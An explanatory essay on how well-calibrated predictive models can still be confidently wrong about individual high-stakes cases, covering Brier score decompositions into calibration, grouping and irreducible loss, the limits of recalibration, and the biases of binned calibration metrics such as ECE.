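# How good average calibration can hide confident errors on individual high-stakes cases

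## What does calibration promise, and about whom?

A predictive model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of all the cases where it gives an event a 90% chance, the event occurs in about 90%. Statisticians developed the idea for weather forecasts, and it is now a common check on medical risk models and neural networks. Calibration describes groups of cases, so a calibrated model can still be far off for a particular patient or image, as long as opposite errors on other cases in the group offset that error.

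*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts cancer. The model gives a set of patients a 60% risk, and 60% of them have cancer. But the set might consist of two halves, one in which everybody has cancer and one in which only 20% do. Out of 100 such patients, 60 would have cancer, 50 in the first half and 10 in the second, so the model is calibrated even though 60% is the wrong risk for every patient.

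The *score* s(x) is the probability that the model outputs for an input x, which here is everything in a patient's file. The *outcome* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a model that answers questions or labels images, the event is usually "the model's answer is correct", and the score is also called its confidence. The *true conditional probability* q(x) is the probability that the outcome is 1 given x. It is 1 for half of these patients and 0.2 for the other half. Whether a single person really has such a probability is disputed, so for now q(x) can be read as the frequency of the event among all patients with the same file.

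*Calibration* then means that, among all cases with score s, the outcome occurs with frequency s, so q(x) averages to s over those cases. *Overconfidence on an input* means that s(x) is higher than q(x) for that input. The cancer model is overconfident by 40 percentage points on the low-risk half, and its scores are 40 points too low on the other half. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) treats the difference q(x) − s(x) as a quantity that varies over the input space. The classical test checks only the average of that difference over inputs with the same score, which is zero here.

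People who know the definition of calibration still mistake a calibrated score for the true probability in an individual case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found papers that define the score that way in plain English, and others that define it correctly but then assume, without saying so, that it is close to the true probability.

### Measuring calibration

Weather forecasters were the first to publish large numbers of probabilities and learn each day what happened. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the definition of calibration its usual form, which groups days with similar forecasts and plots the proportion of rainy days in each group against the forecast. For a well-calibrated forecaster,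 the plot is a diagonal line. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, added that one can take such a forecaster's predictions at face value.

Interest in the calibration of modern neural networks grew largely out of *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared a 5-layer image classifier of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one. The 5-layer network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

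Their main tool was the *reliability diagram*, another name for Dawid's plot. It groups cases with similar scores into bins and plots each bin's outcome frequency against its average score. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average absolute gap between those two values, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

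| Scores in bin | Patients | Average score | Patients with the event | Frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 500 | 0.10 | 70 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 74 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.048. The average score over all 1,000 patients is 0.32, and 320 have the event, so checking only the overall average would reveal no problem. The bins show that the scores are too extreme, with low scores too low and high scores too high. Guo and colleagues also mention the largest gap in any bin, 0.16 here, as the number to monitor in high-risk applications. That gap is still an average over the 100 patients in the bin, and binning has its own defects.

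*Recalibration* repairs this kind of error. It replaces each score with a value that depends only on that score, so in the example every 0.90 might become 0.74. Isotonic regression does this with a step function that never decreases. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. It cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. But two patients with the same score before recalibration still have the same score after it. Recalibration would leave the cancer model's score of 0.6 unchanged.

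### The forecaster who always gives the base rate

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because the only probability announced matches the frequency of rain. Yet the forecasts don't help tell a wet day from a dry one. Dawid makes this point, as do DeGroot and Fienberg, who call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate.

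To catch this, one needs a measure that also rewards telling cases apart. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, supplied one while working at the US Weather Bureau. For a single event, the *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, so lower is better. Brier's worked example has ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's score was about 0.095. Announcing 30% every time would have scored 0.21. (Brier added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so the published figures, 0.19 and 0.42, are twice these.)

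Brier wanted a penalty that nobody could lower by shading a forecast. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports s, the expected penalty is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on s, and the first is smallest when s = q. This makes the penalty a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Another is the *log-loss*, which is −log s if the event happens and −log(1 − s) if it does not, so it penalizes confident misses heavily. Many natural-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the plain distance between score and outcome, a forecaster who believes the event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) argue in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* for insisting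 on proper rules because they encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest.

The cancer model's flaw does worsen its score under a proper scoring rule. Scoring everybody at 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, while the true probabilities would give 0.08. But a hospital would see only the 0.24, and it would not know how much of that comes from the model and how much from chance in the outcomes unless it could split the loss into parts.

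The base-rate forecaster is one end of a long range. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove that a model that outputs the outcome frequency given any summary of the input, however crude, is calibrated. A model that looks only at a patient's age and outputs the cancer rate at that age is calibrated. So is one that uses age and a scan, and so is one that outputs q(x) itself. Their scores all average to the base rate but differ in how far they spread around it. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) ranks calibrated experts by this spread, from the useless base-rate forecaster to a perfect one who says only 0 or 1 and is always right. Passing a calibration test does not show where in this range a model falls.

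### More than two outcomes

With three or more possible answers, "calibrated" can mean several things. The most common meaning, used by Guo and colleagues, is the weakest. It covers only the model's top answer, so among all top answers with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. A stricter version covers each class separately, so among all images to which the model gives a 10% chance of "person", 10% should show a person. The strictest version covers the whole list of probabilities at once, so among all cases given the same list, each class should occur as often as the list predicts.

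Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine two classifiers given the same image. One assigns 90% to "no creature" and 10% to "person", and the other assigns 90% to "no creature" and 10% to "animal". A calibration test that checks only the top answer treats the two outputs as identical, but a self-driving car should perhaps respond to them differently.

They also construct a three-class model that passes both of the weaker tests and fails the strictest. Its top answer always has a score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time overall. But when its full output is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the top answer is right only half the time. When its output is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the first class never occurs. In this example, anyone who conditions on all three numbers in the model's output can see some of the overconfidence.

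Calibration can also depend on which answer the model gives. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.8, 50 of them "benign" and 50 "malignant". If it is right on all 50 "benign" answers and 30 of the "malignant" ones, it is right 80% of the time overall, but a patient who hears "malignant, 80%" should believe 60%. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives an example where the mismatch is large for every class. Weaker tests remain in use because checking the full list of probabilities takes far more data. As *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes, collapsing the list makes calibration easier to estimate but loses information.

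### Why high stakes change the question

Calibration still matters. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, but one overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the calibrated model, QRISK2, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206. For a health service that has to set a budget and a threshold, calibration is close to the right requirement, because the service plans for large groups, and errors that cancel out among men with the same score don't change its totals.

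The man in the consulting room wants to know his own risk. For that he needs what Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration, in which the predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics. They describe this as utopian and advise against aiming for it. Modellers normally check one of the weaker forms of calibration, so it helps to ask which cases any statement about a model averages over.

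| Statement about a model | What it averages over |
|---|---|
| "It is 90% accurate." | All cases, whatever their scores |
| "Average predicted risk equals the event rate." | All cases |
| "Its AUC (a measure of ranking) is 0.77." | All pairs of one case with the event and one without |
| "Its ECE is 2%." | All cases, after errors have cancelled within each bin |
| "Its Brier score is 0.08." | All cases, with chance in the outcomes mixed in |
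| "Of patients with a score of 10%, one in ten has the event." | All cases with that score |
| "When it answers 'malignant' at 80%, it is right 80% of the time." | All cases with that answer and that score |
| "This patient's risk is 60%." | Only cases with the same observable features |

Evidence for an upper row does not establish the last one, but authors sometimes claim more than they have shown. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint-replacement surgery, found several studies that had evidence only for the second row but described that evidence in words that fit a stronger property.

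Two further features of high-stakes work make the averages less informative. Some errors do more harm than others. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but a calibration test gives the two patients the same weight. The cases where errors do the most harm are also often rare. For example, a model might give the same score to 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, and be overconfident by 50 percentage points on each of those 100. The group as a whole would still be perfectly calibrated if the scores for the other 9,900 were too low by about half a percentage point.

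The usual safeguard is *deferral*, which means passing a case to a human or a stronger system instead of acting on the model's output. Guo and colleagues use this to motivate their study: a diagnosis network should pass cases to doctors when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car should rely on other sensors when its vision network is unsure. The simplest rule defers every case with confidence below some threshold. It uses only the score, so it misses the cases where the score is high and q(x) is low. For the 100 cancer patients, a threshold of 0.7 sends all of them to a doctor and a threshold of 0.5 sends none. No threshold separates out the 50 whose real risk is 20%.

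## How can a calibrated score be wrong about individual cases?

The cancer model's expected Brier score of 0.24 combines chance in the outcomes with error in the model's risk estimates for individual patients. Miscalibration would also raise the score, but this model has none. A short calculation separates the three and shows how much individual error a perfectly calibrated model can have.

### Splitting the Brier score

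Take all the cases with the same score s, and let c be the frequency of the event among them. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so its variance in this group is c(1 − c). The mean squared distance from a fixed number to a varying quantity is the squared distance to the quantity's mean, plus its variance. So the Brier score for this group is

(s − c)² + c(1 − c).

In a calibrated model s equals c, and the first term is zero. The second term remains, and the *law of total variance* splits it further. According to this law, the variance of a quantity in a population is the average variance within subgroups plus the variance of the subgroup means. Let each subgroup consist of all cases with the same input x. The outcome then has mean q(x) and variance q(x)(1 − q(x)) within a subgroup, so

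c(1 − c) = variance of q(x) + average of q(x)(1 − q(x)),

where both terms on the right run over the cases with score s. Substituting this into the first formula and averaging over all scores gives

expected Brier score = average of (s − c)² + average variance of q(x) at a given score + average of q(x)(1 − q(x)).

In *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, Kull and Flach (2015) call these terms *calibration loss*, *grouping loss* and *irreducible loss*. Grouping loss gets its name because a model groups cases by giving them the same score. Grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to the *refinement loss*.

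For the cancer model, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.08. Two thirds of the total loss of 0.24 therefore comes from the model. In a calibrated model, the grouping loss equals the mean squared difference between s(x) and q(x), so its square root gives a typical error for a single case. Here the square root is 0.4, and the model is wrong by 40 percentage points about every patient.

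### A thousand cases with a score of 0.9

Suppose a model gives 1,000 cases a score of 0.9 for "the model's answer is correct". For 800 of them, the true probability that the answer is correct is 0.99. For the other 200, it is 0.54, hardly better than a coin flip. The average probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

| | 800 easy cases | 200 hard cases | All 1,000 |
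|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.90 on average |
| Errors the score implies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Errors to expect | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Contribution to grouping loss | 0.8 × 0.09² = 0.0065 | 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.0259 | 0.0324 |
| Contribution to irreducible loss | 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0079 | 0.2 × 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.0497 | 0.0576 |
| Contribution to Brier score | 0.0144 | 0.0756 | 0.0900 |

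The model makes 72 fewer errors on the easy cases than its scores imply and 72 more on the hard ones, so the differences cancel out in the total. But the hard cases, a fifth of all cases, contain about 92 of the 100 expected errors, and the model is overconfident on them by 36 percentage points. If these are also the cases where an error does the most harm, the overall figure of 90% is badly misleading about the risk.

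Some papers give figures twice as large for the same model because they add up the squared differences for both classes ("correct" and "incorrect"), as Brier did. Kull and Flach do this, as do Perez-Lebel and colleagues. In their units, this model has a grouping loss of 0.0648, an irreducible loss of 0.1152 and a total of 0.18.

### Why recalibration cannot separate the two groups

All 1,000 cases have a score of 0.9, so recalibration gives them all the same new score, r. The expected Brier score is then (r − 0.9)² + 0.09, which is lowest when r stays at 0.9. A score of 0.54 would be right for the hard cases but 45 percentage points too low for the easy ones, and giving it to every case would raise the expected Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.22.

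The same holds for any model and any proper scoring rule. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that the refinement loss is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, and the calibration loss is the amount that recalibration removes. If the model had given all 1,000 cases a score of 0.97, its Brier score would have been 0.0949, and perfect recalibration would have lowered it only to 0.09.

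Recalibration also does little for a rule that defers cases below a threshold. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, point out that if recalibration never reverses the order of two scores, any set of cases picked out by a threshold on the new scores could also be picked out by a threshold on the old ones. So recalibration can help a hospital choose where to put the threshold, but it can't help the hospital find the hard cases among patients with the same score. Recalibration can even make the scores slightly worse by merging groups that have different event frequencies. If half the cases have a score of 0.8 and an event frequency of 0.75, and the other half have a score of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.95, then merging them into one score of 0.85 adds 0.01 to the grouping loss.

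To reduce grouping loss, the score has to depend on more of the input, which usually means training a different model. Reducing irreducible loss requires better inputs. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress, the division between the two depends on what information is available to the model. If a new test showed in advance which answers to the 200 hard cases are wrong, and its result were included in x, q would be 0 or 1 for each of those cases. A model that ignored the result would keep its Brier score of 0.09, but 0.0497 of that would change from irreducible loss to grouping loss.

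### Why the best possible accuracy is not enough either

A model can be well calibrated and highly accurate and still get individual scores wrong, as the 1,000-case example shows. Because q is above one half in every case, somebody who knew every q exactly would give the same 1,000 answers as the model and would also be right 90% of the time. The model therefore has the best accuracy that its inputs allow, yet none of its scores equals the true conditional probability.

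Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the general point by constructing such classifiers. One resembles the last layer of a neural network, which takes a list of numbers describing the input, computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability. Inputs with the same weighted sum get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. They make q differ among inputs with the same score, so that it is above the score for half of them and below it by an equal amount for the other half. These errors cancel, which keeps the classifier calibrated. They also keep q and the score on the same side of 0.5, so the accuracy stays optimal. At a score of 0.7, q can then lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

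The errors can be larger when the groups differ in size. If a calibrated model has optimal accuracy, the variance of q among cases with a score s above ½ can be as high as (1 − s)(s − ½). At a score of 0.9, this limit is 0.04, not far above the variance of 0.0324 in the 1,000-case example. Without the accuracy condition, the limit is s(1 − s), or 0.09 at the same score.

Accuracy constrains the scores weakly because it depends only on whether each score is above or below one half. An error that leaves a score on the same side of one half does no harm to someone who only needs the most likely answer. It matters when the decision depends on another threshold, such as acting only if the answer is at least 80% likely to be correct.

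### Questions with a fixed answer

The limit of 0.09 can be reached in practice. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 factual questions, such as the year in which a treaty was signed, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, and gets 900 right. The input x consists of the question and the model's answer. A given answer to a given question is either always correct or always incorrect, so q is either 1 or 0.

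Kull and Flach note that irreducible loss is zero only when the input determines the outcome, as it does here. All of a calibrated model's loss is then grouping loss, which in this example is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The model is overconfident by 90 percentage points on each of the 100 wrong answers and underconfident by 10 on each of the others.

Here are three sets of 1,000 cases that nobody could tell apart from the scores and the overall results.

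| True conditional probabilities | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 in every case | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| q = 0.99 in 800 cases, 0.54 in 200 | 0 | 0.0324 | 0.0576 | 0.09 |
| q = 1 in 900 cases, 0 in 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

In each set, the model is right roughly 900 times, and the reliability diagram has a single point, which lies on the diagonal. But every score is exactly right in the first set and wrong in the third.

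I would not conclude that every calibrated model with a large grouping loss on factual questions is doing badly.

For questions with a fixed answer, grouping loss measures missing knowledge as well as mistakes the model could avoid by using its knowledge better. A person who half remembers a date can reasonably be 90% sure of it, even though the date is settled. But q is defined using everything the input determines, including facts that a reasoner with limited memory and time could not work out. On questions like whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even or odd, a model that gives each possibility 50% therefore has a grouping loss of 0.25, however sensible its answer.

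### Older forms of the split

Meteorologists split the Brier score long before anyone spoke of grouping loss. Berta and colleagues credit Sanders with the first version, in 1963, which had only two parts, calibration and refinement. The version that forecasters still use comes from Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

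*Reliability* is the calibration loss, so lower is better, despite the name. *Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. This is the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. *Resolution* is the variance of the event frequency c across scores, which measures how well the scores sort cases into groups with different frequencies.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how to get all three terms by comparing the Brier scores of three forecasts. We can apply this to the 1,000 patients in the expected calibration error table above, assuming that everyone in a bin has the bin's average score.

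| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The base rate, 0.32, for everybody | 0.2176 |
| The model's scores | 0.1756 |
| The model's scores after perfect recalibration | 0.1715 |

The uncertainty is 0.2176. The resolution is 0.0461, the gap between the first and last rows. The reliability is 0.0041, the gap between the last two rows, so perfect recalibration would remove only about 2% of this model's loss. The remaining 0.1715 is refinement loss. Murphy's formula cannot divide this into grouping loss and irreducible loss because the formula uses only scores and outcomes, not the rest of the input.

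Resolution and grouping loss add up to the total variance of q over all cases, which is the same for every model with the same inputs. So grouping loss is the resolution a model could have gained from its inputs but didn't. Forecasters knew that recalibration would not supply it. Zhu and Ebert's guide to forecast verification explains that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution in the same way. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) credits Murphy and Winkler with observing in 1977 that a forecaster with no calibration loss at the level of groups can still have grouping loss.

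DeGroot and Fienberg extended the calibration-refinement split to every proper scoring rule for binary events. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's three-term split to every proper scoring rule for events with any finite number of outcomes. Kull and Flach then noticed that none of these versions referred to the best possible model, and they introduced q to do so.

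Their general form uses a *divergence* d(p, q), which is the expected penalty for reporting p when the true probability is q, minus the expected penalty for reporting q itself. For any proper scoring rule,

expected loss = average of d(s, c) + average of d(c, q) + average penalty for reporting q.

The proof uses only the facts that the expected penalty for a given report is linear in the true probability and that c is the average of q among cases with the same score. For the Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)², which gives the earlier formula. For the log-loss, d(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the grouping loss is the amount of information about the outcome that the rest of the input adds once the score is known. With natural logarithms, the 1,000-case example has a log-loss of 0.325, of which 0.142 is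 grouping loss and 0.183 is irreducible. Grouping loss makes up 44% of the total, compared with 36% under the Brier score, because the log-loss penalizes confident misses more.

### Sharpness, and what a lower Brier score leaves open

Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, since a forecaster can always make the score's calibration part as small as desired. The base-rate forecaster lacks *sharpness*, meaning scores that spread out from the base rate. Bröcker and Berta et al. both measure sharpness by the spread of the event frequencies c, which makes it another name for resolution. The spread of the raw scores would be a poor measure, because a model can increase it just by making its scores more extreme.

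For models with the same inputs, each gain in sharpness lowers the grouping loss by the same amount. But the gain is also an average, so it may not improve the scores on the cases that matter. Suppose an improved model recognizes 100 of the 200 hard cases and scores them 0.54. The other 900 cases still share one score, which must be 0.94 for the model to stay calibrated. The Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.0756, and the grouping loss falls from 0.0324 to 0.018. But the model is now overconfident by 40 points, up from 36, on the 100 hard cases it still does not recognize.

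A lower Brier score may also come entirely from better calibration, with no gain in sharpness. Kull and Flach compare two models on eight cases. Both models score the same four cases at 0.9, although two are certain and two are coin flips. The other four are all coin flips, which the first model scores at 0.3 and the second at 0.4. The second model has the better Brier score, 0.235 against 0.25 in the one-event form, but the whole difference is in calibration loss. Both models are still overconfident by 40 percentage points on the two coin flips they score at 0.9.

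Calibration loss and refinement loss can also reach their lowest points at different times during training, as Berta and colleagues found with an image classifier. Developers commonly keep the version of a network with the lowest total loss on held-out data, but in this case that version had neither the lowest calibration loss nor the lowest refinement loss. Berta and colleagues suggest choosing the version with the lowest loss after temperature scaling and then recalibrating it, which gave a lower final loss across several kinds of model and data.

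Comparing models after recalibration is generally good practice because, as Bröcker shows, poor calibration can give a better-informed forecaster a worse total score. If two models are well calibrated and use the same inputs, they have the same irreducible loss, so any difference in their Brier scores is a difference in grouping loss. Even then, the ranking can depend on the scoring rule. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose order under the Brier score does not hold under another proper rule. The comparison also gives only the difference between the two grouping losses. Both could be large, and measuring them requires data on how outcomes vary among inputs with the same score.

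## What do bins and summary numbers conceal?

Calibration loss depends only on scores and outcomes, but it is hard to measure directly because most models output a continuous range of scores, and almost no two cases have exactly the same score. Evaluators therefore rely on bins and on summary numbers such as the ECE, both of which can hide confident errors.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model gives half of its answers a score of 0.91 and the other half 0.99. The 0.91 answers are always right and the 0.99 answers are right 90% of the time, so every score is off by 0.09. With ten bins of equal width, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Their average score is 0.95 and 95% of them are right, so the ECE is 0. With fifteen bins, a boundary at 0.933 separates the two halves, and the ECE is 0.09.

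Unlike in the 1,000-case example, where every case had the same score, recalibration could correct the scores here if anyone noticed the error. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that binning lowers the calibration loss and raises the grouping loss. If we treat every score in this bin as 0.95, the calibration loss falls from 0.0081 to 0 and the grouping loss rises by 0.0025.

In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Kumar, Liang and Ma prove that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error and often lowers it. For any choice of bins, they can construct a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

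Adding bins helps only up to a point. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a version of a known impossibility result. If a model's scores can take any value in some interval, no method can estimate the ECE with guaranteed accuracy, however many cases it uses, unless we make an assumption about the outcomes. Without one, the frequency of the event could vary between neighbouring scores too rapidly to detect from any sample.

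Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, assume that answers with higher scores are right at least as often, and argue that this should hold for networks trained in the usual way. The example above violates this assumption, so cancellation on that scale is probably unusual, but a milder version is consistent with it. If the 0.91 answers are right 93% of the time and the 0.99 answers 97%, the bin still shows no gap, yet the 0.99 answers contain three times as many errors as their score implies.

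### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Small samples bias the expected calibration error (ECE) upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 cases a score of 0.9, the number of events will usually not be exactly 90, and the average gap due to chance is about 2.4 percentage points. Because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, chance gaps in different bins never offset each other. Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the chance gaps larger.

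Chatterjee and Barber calculate this bias for a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K equal-width bins and n cases, the average squared gap is about K/(6n). For 15 bins, its square root is 0.11 with 200 cases, 0.05 with 1,000 and 0.016 with 10,000. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that more data removes the bias only if the number of cases per bin keeps growing.

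A published ECE can therefore be too low because of cancellation or too high because of noise. Roelofs and colleagues found both in simulations based on real image classifiers, where they knew the true error. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a further simulation, detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable.

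The placement of the bins also affects the estimate. Equal-width bins divide the range of scores evenly, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases. Image classifiers often score most of their answers near 1, so most cases land in the top equal-width bin and the lower bins have too few for a good estimate. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates in the simulations.

Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers tend to use a few round values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 rated its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and mostly chose values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 13% of its value. With so few distinct confidence values, reporting the accuracy at each value would be simpler than using bins.

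One correction for the bias, from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance from each bin's squared gap. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed then grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues propose adding equal-mass bins as long as the event frequency keeps rising from bin to bin. On ten image classifiers, this method picked the best of three recalibration techniques seven times, compared with three times for the standard ECE. But for the model with scores of 0.91 and 0.99, the method would stop at one bin, because with two bins the event frequency falls from the first to the second, and the estimated error would be 0.

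### Rare cases barely count

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers. It scores 9,950 of them at 0.84 and is right on 84% of those. It scores the other 50 at 0.99 and is right on only 35. A score of 0.99 implies half an error in 50 answers, but there are 15, thirty times as many. Yet these answers add only 0.005 × 0.29 = 0.00145 to the ECE, because they make up 0.5% of the cases.

Nobody would notice a difference of that size, because even a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 0.012 by chance on 10,000 cases with 15 bins. Equal-mass bins make the 50 answers even harder to find. With 15 bins, each holds about 667 cases, so the 50 would share a bin with about 617 well-calibrated ones, and the gap in that bin would be 2.2 percentage points instead of 29.

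*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) objects that the ECE also treats a gap of 5 points the same at every score. If accuracy falls 5 points short of a score of 0.55, the error rate rises from 45% to 50%. At 0.95, the same shortfall doubles the error rate, from 5% to 10%. Which scores the ECE mostly reflects depends on the model. *Beyond ECE* says it mostly reflects low scores, because most cases have them. But according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), a tutorial on the ECE, modern models often put most of their cases in the last few bins, which then get nearly all the weight. For those models, the greater danger at high scores is that overconfident and underconfident cases cancel out within a bin.

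### How many cases a 99.9% claim needs

Even if an evaluator gives the highest scores their own bin, it may contain too few cases to show whether those scores are accurate. Suppose an evaluator checks 100 answers with a score of 0.999 and finds that all of them are correct. If the true error rate were 1%, ten times what the score implies, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

If an evaluator checks n cases and the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough error-free cases to bring that chance down to 0.05 or less. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n has to be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

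| Claimed accuracy | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Only independent cases with scores in the range the claim covers count towards these numbers, so the whole test set may have to be far larger. A single error raises the number of cases needed for 99.9% from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even a model that is right exactly 99.9% of the time would get through 2,995 cases without an error only 5% of the time. A model would need an error rate of about 1 in 28,000 to do so nine times out of ten.

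The same requirement applies to each subgroup for which someone makes the claim. If 3,000 error-free cases come from ten hospitals and one of them supplied 100, the data support 99.9% for the ten hospitals together, in the proportions sampled, but only about 97% for that one. Supporting 99.9% separately for each hospital would take about 30,000 error-free cases, or 53,000 for 95% confidence that all ten claims hold at once. If a subgroup makes up 1% of high-scoring cases, a random sample would need about 300,000 of those cases to include 3,000 from the subgroup.

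### What the replacement measures still average over

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the ECE. The table shows several measures for the model with scores of 0.91 and 0.99, the model with 50 rare cases, and the example with 800 easy and 200 hard cases. The values don't account for sampling noise.

| Measure | Scores of 0.91 and 0.99 | 50 rare cases | 1,000-case example |
|---|---|---|---|
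| ECE with ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.00145 | 0 |
| Largest gap in any of those bins | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| ECE with a separate bin for each score | 0.09 | 0.00145 | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.04 | at most 0.00145 | 0 |
| Calibrated Size Ratio (1 if calibrated) | 5 | 1.145 | 1 |

All of them give the 1,000-case example a perfect result, because they use only scores and outcomes.

The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap in any bin. It exposes the 50 rare cases if they have their own bin, but it is very sensitive to noise in small bins. For example, a bin with a single case and a score of 0.5 has a gap of 0.5 whatever the outcome. Höltgen and Williamson (2023) show in *On the Richness of Calibration* that the maximum and the average are the two extremes of a family of ways to combine gaps, so an evaluator could choose one in between.

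Other measures replace the bins. *Smooth ECE* uses a moving average that gives more weight to cases with closer scores. This removes the sudden changes at bin boundaries, but a wide average still mixes scores of 0.91 and 0.99, and a narrow one is noisy. *V-ECE* (2026) instead trains a classifier on the scores. To estimate the average absolute gap, the classifier only has to learn whether the model's probabilities are too high or too low at each score. Where it gets the direction wrong, it biases the estimate in proportion to the gap.

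Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by score and multiply each case's error (outcome minus score) by that of its neighbour. The products average to zero if the model is calibrated, and tend to be positive if neighbouring scores are wrong in the same direction. On product and restaurant reviews, this measure, *rankECE*, came substantially closer than binned estimates to the best available estimate of the true error. But its generality makes it less sensitive. I calculate from their formula that, with 10,000 cases and evenly spread scores, the associated test would miss a constant gap of 5 percentage points more often than not. Comparing the average score with the event rate would easily detect that gap.

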